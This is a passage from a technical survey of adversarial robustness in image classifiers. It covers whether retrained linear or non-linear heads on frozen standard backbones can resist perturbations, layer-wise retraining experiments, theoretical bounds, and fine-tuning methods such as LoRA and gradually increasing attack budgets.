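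Tsipras and colleagues then trained a classifier in the ordinary way on only the pixels most strongly correlated with the label. With few enough pixels, it was more robust than the adversarially trained classifier. The raw pixels therefore contained robust information that an ordinary linear head used badly, as in the first row of the table of four cases.

They also prove that this can happen in a mathematical model. One feature equals the label y 95% of the time, and many others are normally distributed with variance 1 and a small mean of ηy. Averaging enough of the weak features predicts the label almost perfectly, but an attacker who can change each feature by 2η can shift all their means from ηy to −ηy. A standard linear classifier reaches more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy. An adversarially trained one relies on the single strong feature and reaches 95% on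 both.

Both examples concern the data, and both depend on a limit on how much each pixel can change. An attacker with a budget of 0.20 can change a pixel by at most 0.20, so a sufficiently informative pixel is safe. This limit does not apply to the units of a penultimate layer, which can change by much more than any pixel. A linear head can use robust features if it receives them, but these results do not show that a standard backbone produces them.

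### Robust patterns in the network's responses

A standard network does respond to the patterns that robust networks use. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) applied Ilyas and colleagues' matching procedure to the CIFAR-10 test images instead of the training images, then tested an unmodified standard ResNet-50 on the results. Its accuracy was 94.1% on the ordinary test set, 79.9% on images matched to a slightly robust network (trained at an L2 budget of 1/16), 69.2% on images matched to a network trained at a budget of 1/2, and only 58.3% on images matched to another standard network.

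This evidence describes how the whole network behaves with its original head and without an attacker. For the 79.9%, Springer and colleagues favour the explanation that many brittle features respond to small parts of larger, robust patterns, so the network need not have unused robust features. For example, a unit that detects the texture of a dog's nose will respond to most pictures of dogs, including pictures that keep only robust content. An attacker can still trigger the unit by adding a little of that texture to a picture of a cat.

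To test this idea, they trained classifiers on mislabelled images like those described above, whose labels depended on brittle features. In the stricter version, the robust features indicated the wrong class, so any success on the matched test images had to come from brittle features that respond to robust patterns. On the images matched to robust networks, accuracy was slightly above chance for CIFAR-10 (11.1% to 14.3%, compared with 10% for guessing) and more clearly above it for a nine-class version of ImageNet (21.8% to 24.4%, compared with about 11%).

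A linear head can undo linear mixing by subtracting one unit from another, but this kind of entanglement is harder to undo. A texture detector gives a single non-linear response to the image, and the backbone may not contain a second unit for the head to subtract, one that responds to the attacker's texture but not to a real nose. Springer and colleagues did not train or attack new heads, so their results do not show how often such a unit exists.

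### Features from the tangent kernel

*What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* looks for robust features in a different part of the network. The neural tangent kernel measures how similarly two images depend on the network's weights θ:

$$\Theta(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x').$$

Very wide networks trained with small steps behave like linear models on the gradients ∇f(x). The prediction of such a network can be written as a sum of functions, one for each eigenvector of the training images' kernel matrix. The paper treats each function as a feature and measures how well it classifies images by itself, before and after a single-step attack on that function.

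For networks that distinguish cars from planes in CIFAR-10, the features with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust, while many with smaller eigenvalues were useful but brittle. Gradient descent fits the directions with large eigenvalues first, so these networks learn robust features early and add brittle ones as training continues. But the paper reports that discarding the later features did not leave a robust classifier, and that keeping only robust features could not combine good accuracy with robustness.

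The paper's definition of robustness makes this less surprising. It counts a feature as robust if an attack fails to reduce its accuracy to nearly zero, even if the remaining accuracy is below the 50% expected from guessing between two classes. The single-step attack may also have missed harmful perturbations. Adding up features that are robust only in this weak sense doesn't necessarily produce a robust classifier.

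These features belong to the function of the whole network, but they have an exact connection to the penultimate layer. Suppose f(x) = w·g(x), where w is the head's weights and φ is the backbone's. The gradient with respect to w is simply g(x), so

$$\Theta(x,x')=g(x)\cdot g(x')+\nabla_\varphi f(x)\cdot\nabla_\varphi f(x').$$

A new head can use only the features behind the first term. The robust functions found in the kernel also draw on the second term, which depends on the backbone's weights, so a new head may be unable to form them from g(x) alone. But the failed attempt to keep only robust functions does not rule out a robust head, because it tested only selections from one trained predictor, not every possible linear combination.

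Holstege and colleagues' whitening method helps when spurious features have a large variance, because it makes other directions easier to use. But if robust features tend to have a large variance and brittle ones a small variance, as in the tangent kernel, whitening could make an ordinary head more vulnerable to attack.

The paper also tracked the kernel of a convolutional network during training on CIFAR-10. Under adversarial training at 8/255, the kernel's leading directions changed substantially and came to dominate the rest more than under ordinary training. Adversarial training therefore changed the tangent features themselves as well as their weights.

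### Evidence from the penultimate features

The most direct evidence still comes from Davchev and colleagues and Hua and colleagues, who fitted adversarial heads to standard backbones. These heads failed, so the backbones probably held little information that a linear layer could decode robustly under perturbations of about 8/255.

It is less clear whether a non-linear head could do better. Shafahi and colleagues trained their deeper heads only on clean images. Rando and colleagues trained one adversarially, but it worked only at small perturbation budgets.

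In the control for their robust-dataset experiment, Ilyas and colleagues modified a starting image until its penultimate features in a standard network closely matched those of a target image x. The result, x_r, still looked more like the starting image than like x. Any head on that backbone, linear or not, would give x_r and x nearly the same scores, because their features are nearly the same. The visible content of an image therefore does little to determine its features in a standard network. When they used a robust backbone instead, the modified images looked like the target.

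Ilyas and colleagues did not limit how far x_r could move from its starting image, so this is not yet a collision within a perturbation budget. Adding that limit would be a small change to their procedure. If the features of differently labelled images still matched almost exactly with a limit of 8/255, only an extremely steep head could be robust on both images. If the features stayed clearly apart, a non-linear head might still be robust even if a linear one were not.

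## Why a new head cannot repair standard features

An adversarial perturbation makes only a tiny change to the pixels but changes the scores enough to alter the prediction, so its effect must grow as it passes through the network. If it grew only in the head, a new head could stop it. But in experiments that retrain different parts of a network, much of the damage occurs in earlier layers, which last-layer retraining leaves frozen.

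### How far a perturbation moves each layer

Write g_ℓ(x) for the activations after layer ℓ, and D_ℓ for the average distance between the activations of two images from different classes. The relative displacement at layer ℓ is

$$\rho_\ell=\frac{1}{D_\ell}\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big\|g_\ell(x_i+\delta_i)-g_\ell(x_i)\big\|_2 .$$

At the penultimate layer, the average on the right is the adversarial sensitivity score if each δᵢ is the perturbation that moves the features furthest. Dividing by D_ℓ makes that score independent of the features' scale.

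In pixel space, an adversarial perturbation is small compared with the distance between images. If the values of two CIFAR-10 images typically differ by a quarter of the range, the images are about 14 apart in L2 distance. A perturbation that changes every value by 8/255 has an L2 length of 1.74, about an eighth of that distance.

Late in training, the penultimate-layer features of each class tend to contract to a single point, and the points for different classes end up equally far apart, like the corners of a regular simplex. This is called neural collapse. The decision boundaries then lie halfway between corners, so an attack succeeds only if it moves the features at least half the distance between classes. Su, Zhang and Tsilivis (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, found that small attacks destroy this arrangement and that perturbed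 examples "leap" from one corner to another. A complete leap means a ratio of about 1, eight times the pixel ratio in the example above. If a perturbed cat image lands exactly on the dog corner, it has the same features as a clean dog image, so no head can label both correctly.

In adversarially trained networks, Su and colleagues found that clean and perturbed features form aligned simplices, so the nearest class centre still reliably predicts the label. They also found that a network's earlier layers, unlike its later ones, keep a reliable class geometry on perturbed data. But a low ratio at an early layer shows only that the perturbation from this particular attack has not yet grown there. Measuring how fragile the layer is requires attacking it directly, as Fort and Lakshminarayanan did when they broke their early-layer heads.

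### Retraining one end of the network

Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, looked for the source of the vulnerability by retraining one part of a network at a time. They divided VGG-11, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 into six modules each, at the points where the network reduces the resolution of its feature maps. They first trained a whole network, using either clean or adversarial training. Then they chose a boundary between modules, reinitialized the modules on one side with random weights, and retrained them while keeping the other side frozen.

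On CIFAR-10, the adversarial training used seven PGD steps of 2/255 at a budget of 8/255 and ran for 300 epochs. During adversarial retraining, half of the images in each batch were clean, to preserve clean accuracy. The test attack was PGD with 200 steps. The results had the same pattern for all four architectures.

| Starting network | Retrained part | Retraining | Result on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
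| Standard | Modules before the cut | Adversarial | Robust |
| Standard | Modules after the cut | Adversarial | Not robust if the early modules stay frozen |
| Robust | Modules before the cut | Natural | Robustness lost after retraining only the first two modules |
| Robust | Modules after the cut | Natural | Robust if the early modules stay frozen |

The second row includes adversarial linear probing as its extreme case, because the last module of a ResNet is the linear head. Retraining from an earlier module onward makes the trainable part non-linear and much larger. In a ResNet-18, the last convolutional module has about 8.4 million weights, three quarters of the network's total, while a ten-class head has about 5,000. Even with that much capacity, retraining the late modules did not produce a robust network.

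This bears directly on the head. The late modules could always return to their original weights and change only the head, so the best achievable robust accuracies satisfy

$$A^*_{\text{head}}\;\le\;A^*_{\text{late modules}}\;\le\;A^*_{\text{all weights}}.$$

If no setting of the late modules is robust, no new head is robust either. The experiment cannot prove that no robust setting exists, because training several layers is not a convex problem and may have missed a good solution. However, training only the head is convex, and that also failed in experiments by Davchev and colleagues and by Hua and colleagues. It is unlikely that both searches missed a robust classifier for unrelated reasons.

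In the first row, the late modules and the head keep the weights they learned from clean images, and the network still becomes robust once its early modules have adapted. The original head was therefore good enough for a robust classifier if it received different features.

Siddiqui and Breuel repeated the experiment layer by layer on a ResNet-18. The first layer brought the largest gain, the next few added more, and there was little further gain after the seventh. In the standard ResNet-18 design, those seven layers hold only about 3% of the weights. Siddiqui and Breuel also tried every combination of modules, in case early and late ones had to change together. Median robust accuracy dropped whenever the early modules lacked adversarial training.

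These tests used PGD from a single starting point, and Siddiqui and Breuel acknowledge that stronger attacks exist. A stronger attack could only make the failures worse, but it might reduce the successes. Surprisingly, when they reset individual early layers of a standard ResNet-50 to random weights without retraining, its accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 rose significantly. They take this as a sign that ordinary training creates the vulnerability. But the attack may have failed because the mismatched layer made the network's gradients less useful to PGD, so this result particularly needs testing with a stronger attack.

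### Are the early layers "necessary and sufficient"?

Siddiqui and Breuel conclude that retraining only the early layers is "both necessary and sufficient" for robustness. Their ImageNet experiment supports "necessary" better than "sufficient". On a ResNet-50, leaving the first two modules out of the retraining again gave poor robustness. But retraining the first modules alone was no longer enough, and the third, fourth and fifth of the six modules also played a dominant role. The fifth is the last before the head, so the claim holds only if "early" means most of the backbone.

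The ImageNet experiment also differed in using a budget of 4/255, single-step adversarial training and no clean images during retraining. Siddiqui and Breuel suggest the larger dataset matters, because most of the network's weights are in its later modules. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with 224 × 224 images, the later modules already mattered more than on CIFAR-10. They attribute that shift to objects filling more of the image, so recognising them requires units that cover a larger area. Either explanation would limit the CIFAR-10 result to small images or small datasets.

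Adversarially trained early layers also do not guarantee a robust network. In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) adversarially trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, froze its first layers, and gave all later layers new random weights. After they trained those later layers on clean data for 50 epochs, robust accuracy was 0%. Across their experiments, the first retrained layer ranged from the 9th to the 29th of 31 convolutional layers. Adversarial training of the same later layers then restored the original robustness, usually in fewer than 50 epochs.

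This conflicts with the last row of the table, where natural retraining of the late modules preserved robustness. The attacks and training recipes differ (Allen-Zhu and Li mainly used an L2 budget of 1 with random noise), and the published results do not settle which difference matters. Shafahi and colleagues found an intermediate result, in which networks lost robustness only when natural retraining went beyond the last few layers. Training the early layers can make a network robust while the later layers stay fixed, but robust early layers do not guarantee that the network will stay robust when the later layers are retrained.

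### Features that clean images do not produce

An attack could fool a network by giving an image of a cat the features of a dog, or by producing features that no clean image has. Siddiqui and Breuel investigated which happens by plotting activations from four successive blocks of a ResNet-50. They took 100 activation vectors from random positions in each of 1,000 images and plotted them with t-SNE, which places similar vectors close together in two dimensions.

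In the standard network, the distributions of clean and attacked vectors already differed after the first block and hardly overlapped after the fourth. In the adversarially trained network, they nearly coincided, even in the positions of their peaks. Two other plotting methods and a second dataset showed the same pattern. Siddiqui and Breuel infer that attacks on standard networks create novel features, while successful attacks on robust networks turn one familiar kind of feature into another.

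This seems to contradict the leaps between simplex corners, because if attacked cats had exactly the features of clean dogs, the two distributions would overlap. The discrepancy may arise partly because the two papers measured different things. The plots show activations at single positions in the feature maps, before the network averages them into one vector per image. An attack can also move features toward another class and overshoot, leaving them closest to the dog corner but still unlike those of any real dog. In addition, t-SNE preserves neighbourhoods rather than distances, so a small but consistent shift can look like complete separation. The plots therefore do not show how large the shift is, though the relative displacement at each layer would.

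A new head can use novel features to recognise attacked images, as Rando and colleagues' head did. This may not help against an attacker who responds with different perturbations, because those may produce novel features that a plot of one attack's results does not show.

### Dense mixtures in the hidden weights

Allen-Zhu and Li also offer a theory of how ordinary training produces fragile hidden layers. Each image in their model is a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary,

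$$x=Mz+\xi .$$

The d columns of M are patterns at right angles to one another. Only about k of the d entries of z are non-zero, and ξ is noise. The label is the sign of w\*·z, and the entries of w\* are all similar in size. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero until their input passes a threshold. Its output weights stay fixed at 1, so any change in robustness comes from the hidden layer.

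Ideally, each hidden unit would detect a single pattern Mⱼ. After clean training, many units instead have weights of roughly the form

$$w_i\approx M_j+\frac{k}{d}\sum_{j'\ne j}w^*_{j'}M_{j'} .$$

The sum is a dense mixture containing a small amount of every other pattern. It accumulates because the direction Mw\* correlates with the label on average, so each gradient step adds a little of it to every unit. Clean images contain few patterns and barely activate the mixture, so clean training does little to remove it. An attacker can activate it strongly by adding all the patterns at once.

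Suppose there are 10,000 patterns, 25 of them are present in each image with strength ±0.2, and the entries of w\* are ±1. Each image then has length 1, and its score is typically about 1 in absolute value. On a clean image, the mixture contributes only about 0.0025 to each active unit. A perturbation of length 0.2 along the mixture shifts each active unit by 0.05, always against the correct label. Over 25 active units, these shifts add up to 1.25, which is enough to reverse a typical score.

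Allen-Zhu and Li prove that clean training in this model gives nearly perfect clean accuracy and nearly zero robust accuracy. This holds even with unlimited data and a penalty on large weights, so overfitting cannot be the cause of the poor robustness. Adversarial training that starts from the clean network achieves nearly perfect robust accuracy while changing the hidden weights by a vanishing fraction of their size. Allen-Zhu and Li call this process feature purification.

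The theorem separates the two networks only over a narrow range of budgets. Clean training fails at L2 budgets above k^−(0.5+10c), and adversarial training provably succeeds up to k^−(0.5+c), where c is a small constant. With c = 0.01 and k = 1,000, the second budget is only 1.9 times the first. The theorem also covers only networks with a single hidden layer, trained on simplified data. Allen-Zhu and Li note that on other data, such as well-conditioned mixtures of Gaussian clusters, clean training alone finds the most robust classifier.

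Their experiments on real networks are consistent with purification. In AlexNet and ResNet-34, most units had similar weights before and after adversarial training, and both sets of weights had little in common with the random initialization. Adversarial training at 8/255 also reached similar robust accuracy from clean-trained weights (46.0%) and random ones (45.7%). Purification resembles the entanglement that Springer and colleagues proposed, since the robust and brittle parts are in the same unit.

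If this account is right, standard features are close to robust ones, but the correction has to happen inside the hidden units, because a linear head receives each unit's output after the mixture has contributed to it. But the theorem does not cover retrained heads, and a head could cancel the mixture if several units detected the same pattern but contained different amounts of the mixture.

Allen-Zhu and Li prove a second theorem, which does concern linear heads. No linear head on the tangent-kernel features of the same network at its random starting weights does meaningfully better than chance under small L-infinity perturbations, however it is trained. A linear classifier on the raw input has the same limitation, even when it can separate the clean classes perfectly. This is because a linear rule adds up all the small disturbances, while ReLU units with suitable weights can cut them off.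 But the theorem covers only the features of an untrained network, so it leaves open what a head could do with features learned from clean images.

### Limits that apply to every head

Two papers derive limits for a fixed backbone that hold for any classifier on top of it, linear or not. Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020), in *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization*, base theirs on mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For C equally common classes, their theorem implies

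$$\text{best robust accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{I_{\min}+\log 2}{\log C},\qquad I_{\min}=\inf_{X'} I\big(X';g(X')\big).$$

Here X′ ranges over all the image distributions an attacker can produce by moving each image at most ε. In the proof, the label determines the image distribution, the attacker perturbs the image, the backbone computes features, and the head makes a prediction. None of these steps can add information about the label. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then converts the limited information into a minimum error rate.

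With ten classes, the upper bound on accuracy never falls below log 2 / log 10, or 30%, even when the features reveal nothing about the attacked image and the best possible accuracy is 10%. With two classes the minimum is 100%, so the bound excludes nothing. Zhu and colleagues computed bounds of about 30%, essentially the minimum, for standard CIFAR-10 networks, whose measured robust accuracy was close to zero. For a robust DenseNet-121, an estimated I_min of 1.08 gave a bound of 77.0%, while their robust networks had about 50% accuracy under attack.

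These values come from the final class scores, but a new head receives the penultimate features, which may contain information that the original head discarded. The 30% bound therefore does not apply to a new head. The estimates also don't certify a limit on accuracy, because that requires an upper bound on mutual information, and the neural estimator approaches mutual information from below. The formula also counts information about the whole image, so features that preserved only the background would score well but be useless for classification. The same proof works with information about the label alone, which gives a tighter bound but requires labels.

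Bhagoji and colleagues search for collisions between the features of differently labelled images instead of estimating information. If two images collide, the probabilities that any head assigns to their correct labels under attack add up to at most 1. The collisions across a dataset therefore give a lower bound on the loss of every head.

For a linear layer Lx + k and an L2 attacker, the smallest budget that makes u and v collide has an exact formula,

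$$\varepsilon^*(u,v)=\tfrac12\big\|V^\top(u-v)\big\|_2 ,$$

where the columns of V span the directions that the layer does not discard. Without the layer, the attacker would need half the full distance between the images. If the layer keeps only a quarter of the squared distance, half that budget is enough. For ReLU networks, Bhagoji and colleagues solve a sequence of convex problems, one for each pattern of active units, because PGD proved ineffective at finding exact collisions.

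If a layer maps two different inputs to the same features, later layers cannot tell them apart. This is one reason a new head would be unable to repair damage in the early layers. On two-class versions of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Bhagoji and colleagues found that ReLU units and layers that reduce the number of dimensions can each significantly lower the best achievable robustness. Their networks are small, and nobody appears to have computed such bounds on robustness for the penultimate features of a large standard backbone.

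### Adversarial heads on random features

Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, derive an exact result for a head trained against attacks on a frozen layer. The layer consists of N ReLU units with random weights W. The inputs are Gaussian vectors with d entries, the target is a linear function of the input plus noise, and the head θ minimises squared error on n examples under L2 attacks. When N, n and d are large and grow in proportion, the training problem becomes equivalent to minimising

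$$\frac1{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(\big|y_i-\theta^\top\sigma(Wx_i)\big|+\varepsilon\,\|J\theta\|_2\Big)^2 .$$

The matrix J depends only on the frozen weights, and σ is the ReLU function shifted to have mean zero. The attack therefore acts as a penalty on the head, much like the one Ribeiro and colleagues found for attacks on the features themselves. Here, however, the frozen layer determines which heads are penalised most.

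Without an attack, adding features eventually lowers the error and the best model is infinitely wide, but under attack, more features often raise the robust error. With three examples per input dimension and a budget of 1 or more, the trained head did worse than a head of zeros at every number of features. In these units, a budget of 1 lets the attacker shift the true signal by one standard deviation, so even knowing the true linear function would help little. Without noise, the best multiple of that function has a worst-case squared error of about 0.90, compared with 1 for always predicting zero.

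A head of zeros on the same features performed better on new data, so this failure is due to overfitting, not a lack of robust information in the features. Overfitting is unlikely to explain failed probes on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images for at most a few thousand features, but it is more plausible for tasks with few labels. The theory also assumes random features and regression, so it cannot show whether features learned from clean images support a robust classifier.

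### Standard transformers that adapt from examples

A transformer can also adapt to a new task without new weights, using labelled examples in its input. In *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, Kumano (2026) proves that clean pretraining can make this adaptation fragile. Each task has two Gaussian classes with means ±μ and a shared covariance Σ, in a randomly rotated coordinate system. The transformer receives clean examples and must classify an attacked query.

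In unrotated coordinates, the best classifier for clean queries has weights Σ⁻¹μ, while the most robust one has weights

$$(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu ,$$

where τ increases with the attack budget. Take μ = (1, 1) and variances of 1 and 0.01. The clean rule has weights (1, 100), because the second coordinate is much less noisy. With τ = 1, which corresponds to an L2 budget of about 1.11, the robust rule has weights of about (0.5, 0.99). Both rules classify more than 99% of clean queries correctly. Under attack, the clean rule is right on 16% and the robust one on 69%.

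Kumano proves that in such cases a transformer with standard pretraining falls short of the best robust accuracy by a fixed amount, even with unlimited tasks and examples, while an adversarially pretrained one can approach that accuracy. The gap disappears if μ lies entirely in directions of equal variance, because the two rules then point the same way. The theorem assumes linear attention, enough layers, and tasks that share μ and Σ up to rotation.

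It also does not apply to a head trained on attacked inputs. The examples contain the information needed for the robust rule, and a linear classifier trained adversarially on the raw inputs could learn that rule. The frozen procedure that turns examples into a classifier fails to learn it.

Kumano also tested six-layer transformers with softmax attention on two-class tasks made from unseen image classes. On Caltech-256, robust accuracy was 23.8% after standard pretraining and 62.4% after adversarial pretraining. On Tiny ImageNet, it was 27.6% after standard pretraining and 52.8% after adversarial pretraining. Guessing gives 50% in a two-class task, so 52.8% shows little useful robustness.

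### Would a non-linear head do better?

The explanations make different predictions about replacing the linear head with a small network.

| Suspected cause | Linear head trained against attacks | Non-linear head trained against attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Images of different classes collide in feature space | Fails | Fails |
| Attacked features contain too little label information | Fails | Fails |
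| Small dense mixtures in the hidden units | Probably fails | May succeed |
| Too many features for the number of images | Overfits | No prediction |
| Clean training selects the wrong linear rule | May succeed | May succeed |

A non-linear head could help with dense mixtures because the attack shifts each unit only slightly. In the example with 10,000 patterns, the true strengths are −0.2, 0 and 0.2, and the attack shifts each active unit by 0.05. A head that rounded every unit to the nearest allowed strength before adding them up would remove this shift. Real features have no fixed levels, and an attacker could target the rounding instead, so the gain might be much smaller in practice.

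In the most direct test, Zhu and colleagues trained a small convolutional encoder without labels on CIFAR-10, froze its 64 output features, and fitted both a linear head and a two-layer network. They trained their robust encoder to keep as much information as possible under attack. The table gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under a seven-step PGD attack at 8/255.

| Encoder | Head training | Linear head | Two-layer head |
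|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Natural | 47.01% / 0.15% | 58.77% / 0.22% |
| Standard | Adversarial | 22.79% / 10.28% | 29.75% / 15.08% |
| Robust | Natural | 50.29% / 10.98% | 62.54% / 14.06% |
| Robust | Adversarial | 43.55% / 25.15% | 52.34% / 31.52% |

On the standard encoder, the adversarial linear head had no higher robust accuracy than the 10% from always guessing the same class. The two-layer head's robust accuracy was about five points higher, but training halved its clean accuracy. Some of those five points might disappear under a stronger attack, since the attack used only seven PGD steps and deeper heads can mask the gradients that PGD needs. On the robust encoder, the same two-layer head reached twice the robust accuracy it had on the standard one, so the procedure can produce a more robust head when the features support it.

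The encoder was weak even on clean images, and a non-linear head might do better on features from a large supervised backbone. In the closest test, Siddiqui and Breuel's late modules acted as deep non-linear heads on the intermediate features of supervised networks, and adversarial training failed to make them robust at 8/255. No comparable test exists for perturbations around 1/255, where standard features still keep some of their accuracy.

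## What to change when the head is not enough

If no new head makes a frozen backbone robust enough, something before the head has to change. The smallest change is to clean the image before it reaches the backbone, without changing any weights. A larger one is to train a small share of the backbone's weights, and the largest is to retrain all of them. Fine-tuning can destroy robustness as well as add it, so an adversarially trained backbone needs different treatment from a standard one.

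### Cleaning the input

Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, put a trained denoiser D in front of a fixed classifier and combined it with randomised smoothing. This technique adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the class with the most votes:

$$h(x)=\arg\max_k\;\Pr_{\eta\sim N(0,\sigma^2I)}\Big[\arg\max_j\big(Wg(D(x+\eta))\big)_j=k\Big].$$

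If the winning class has probability p > ½, no perturbation with an L2 length below

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.98, R is about 0.51. A small shift of the image barely changes the distribution of its noisy copies, so it cannot overturn a large majority. Sampling only estimates p, so the guarantee holds with a chosen confidence and takes thousands of passes per image. The denoiser is there because standard classifiers do badly on very noisy images.

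*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) used an existing diffusion model as the denoiser, without retraining anything. It certified 71% accuracy on ImageNet at an L2 budget of 0.5, 30 points more than denoised smoothing. This figure is a lower bound on robust accuracy, unlike accuracy under an attack.

An L2 budget of 0.5 is small, however. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 image, it changes each value by about a third of a brightness level. The certificate therefore covers L-infinity perturbations of 0.25/255, which already remove much of the accuracy of natural heads on standard backbones. It does not cover perturbations of 4/255, whose L2 length can reach 6.1.

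Success here comes from the noise, the denoiser and the vote, not from robust features in the backbone, so A\*(g, ε) stays the same. The proof makes no assumption about g, and an attacker who could alter the image after the denoiser would fool the backbone as easily as before. The result establishes that the frozen features are good enough once the input is clean.

### Small trainable additions to a standard backbone

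The next smallest change trains a few weights inside the backbone. Hua and colleagues compared several such methods, all trained against attacks. Prompt tuning adds ten learned vectors to the input of every transformer layer. Bias tuning updates only the constants that layers add to their outputs. LoRA adds a trainable product of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix W₀, so that a layer computes

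$$h=W_0x+BAx .$$

With the paper's settings, LoRA adds about 590,000 weights to a ViT-B, less than 1% of the network. The table gives PGD-10 accuracy at 8/255 for models that start from standard ImageNet backbones.

| Trainable part, besides the head | CIFAR-10, ViT | CIFAR-10, Swin | Caltech256, ViT | Caltech256, Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.21% | 1.62% | 0.50% | 0.60% |
| Prompts | 31.40% | 35.12% | 9.89% | 18.36% |
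| Biases | 31.19% | 35.02% | 16.07% | 1.44% |
| LoRA | 47.68% | 47.67% | 1.07% | 0.28% |
| Adapters | 29.13% | 32.83% | 10.94% | 10.27% |
| All weights | 50.45% | 51.79% | 25.91% | 34.77% |

On CIFAR-10, LoRA comes within about four points of full fine-tuning, so a standard backbone can become much more robust without large changes to its weights. On Caltech256, no small addition reaches 20%.

LoRA probably fails on Caltech256 because training did not find a much better solution that was available. Its clean accuracy there is about 1% on ViT and 0.3% on Swin, close to random guessing among 257 classes. Setting LoRA's B matrix to zero would restore the frozen backbone, and a linear head on the frozen ViT reaches 53.8% clean accuracy.

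The ranking changes when the backbone is robust. On Caltech256 with the robust ViT, every small addition reaches 45% to 47%, while full fine-tuning reaches 36.7%. Small additions work best when the backbone already has robust features to preserve.

### Raising the budget gradually

Full adversarial fine-tuning of a standard backbone can also fail. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) studied this problem on five datasets with few images per class. The hardest was FGVC-Aircraft, where the task is to classify 100 aircraft variants. Training Swin and ViT with perturbations of 1/255 lowered clean accuracy by up to 14% compared with ordinary fine-tuning. At 4/255 the drop was at least 10%, and in the worst cases the network barely learned the task.

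The failures coincided with a slow start in training. In ordinary fine-tuning, validation accuracy rises from the first epoch. In these 50-epoch runs at 4/255, clean accuracy did not pass 5% until around epoch 10 on Caltech256, around epoch 25 on Stanford Cars and after epoch 30 on Aircraft. On Cars, the clean and adversarial losses stayed almost equal for the first 20 epochs. A network whose output did not depend on its input would behave this way, much like the near-zero heads that adversarial probing can produce on standard features.

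Ngnawé and colleagues therefore changed the training budget over time. At epoch t they trained with α(t)ε, where

$$\alpha(t)=\begin{cases}0 & t<T_1\\[2pt] \dfrac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1} & T_1\le t<T_2\\[4pt] 1 & t\ge T_2.\end{cases}$$

The schedule used T₁ = 12 and T₂ = 37, so the network first learns the task on clean images and then trains against steadily stronger attacks. The table compares this schedule with a fixed budget. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under a ten-step attack with an automatic step size. ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional network.

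| Standard backbone | Target task | Budget | Fixed budget | Schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | Aircraft | 4/255 | 7.7% / 4.8% | 73.8% / 32.0% |
| Swin | Caltech256 | 4/255 | 80.0% / 57.2% | 85.4% / 56.4% |
| ConvNeXt | Stanford Dogs | 4/255 | 68.9% / 31.6% | 78.4% / 26.3% |
| CLIP ConvNeXt | Stanford Cars | 4/255 | 2.8% / 1.6% | 90.9% / 74.1% |
| Swin | Aircraft | 8/255 | 4.2% / 2.7% | 69.2% / 22.4% |
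| Swin | Caltech256 | 8/255 | 68.9% / 38.1% | 80.3% / 38.7% |
| CLIP ConvNeXt | Stanford Cars | 8/255 | 1.3% / 1.1% | 90.0% / 55.2% |

The schedule prevents runs from failing, but it does not always improve runs that already work. At 4/255, the fixed budget gave higher robust accuracy in 9 of 30 combinations of backbone and dataset. At 8/255, the schedule was better in 27 of 30 according to the paper's table, although the number in the text is 28.

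The paper puts more weight on "expected robustness", the average accuracy when the attacker's budget is drawn uniformly between zero and ε. The schedule improved this measure in all 60 comparisons. But for ConvNeXt on Stanford Dogs at 4/255, expected robustness rose from 50.6% to 53.2% while accuracy at the full budget fell by five percentage points. A deliberate attacker has no reason to use less than the full budget, so anyone defending against one should choose by full-budget accuracy.

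Experiments with Swin on Cars at 4/255 support increasing the budget gradually. When it jumped from zero to full strength after epoch 12, clean accuracy fell to 1.9% by the end of training, so learning the task first is not enough. A ramp from epoch 5 to epoch 25 gave higher robust accuracy than the published settings (48.6% versus 43.2%) but lower clean accuracy (81.1% versus 84.7%).

The main gains remain under AutoAttack. In the four scheduled Swin runs that Ngnawé and colleagues retested on Cars and Aircraft, it lowered robust accuracy by only 0.6 to 1.2 points. A training run took 15 minutes to an hour on four H100 GPUs, but testing one network with AutoAttack over a range of perturbation budgets took at least four hours.

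### Does robust pretraining still matter?

With a good schedule, a standard backbone can sometimes beat a robust one. The next table gives robust accuracy at 4/255 for three ConvNeXt backbones tested by Ngnawé and colleagues. The two standard backbones used the schedule, and the robust one used a fixed budget, which worked better for it.

| Target task | Supervised, standard | CLIP, standard | Supervised, robust |
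|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 38.0% | 50.7% | 62.0% |
| Caltech256 | 61.5% | 52.7% | 67.1% |
| Stanford Cars | 57.7% | 74.1% | 68.4% |

The robust backbone leads by 11 points on Aircraft and almost 6 on Caltech256, while CLIP leads by almost 6 on Cars. Hua and colleagues had found no benefit from CLIP, but they trained with a fixed budget, and both CLIP backbones in the newer study almost completely failed on Cars when trained that way. Their result may therefore reflect the training procedure more than CLIP pretraining.

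*A Guide to Robust Generalization* covers far more backbones, 40 in total, with two training losses on six small datasets. It compares full adversarial fine-tuning for 50 epochs, the same for 5 epochs, and adversarial linear probing for 50 epochs. The score sums five accuracies (on clean images, on corrupted images and under attacks in three norms) over the six datasets, so its maximum is 30. The table shows the best scores divided by 30, which gives average accuracies.

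| Training | Best configuration | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
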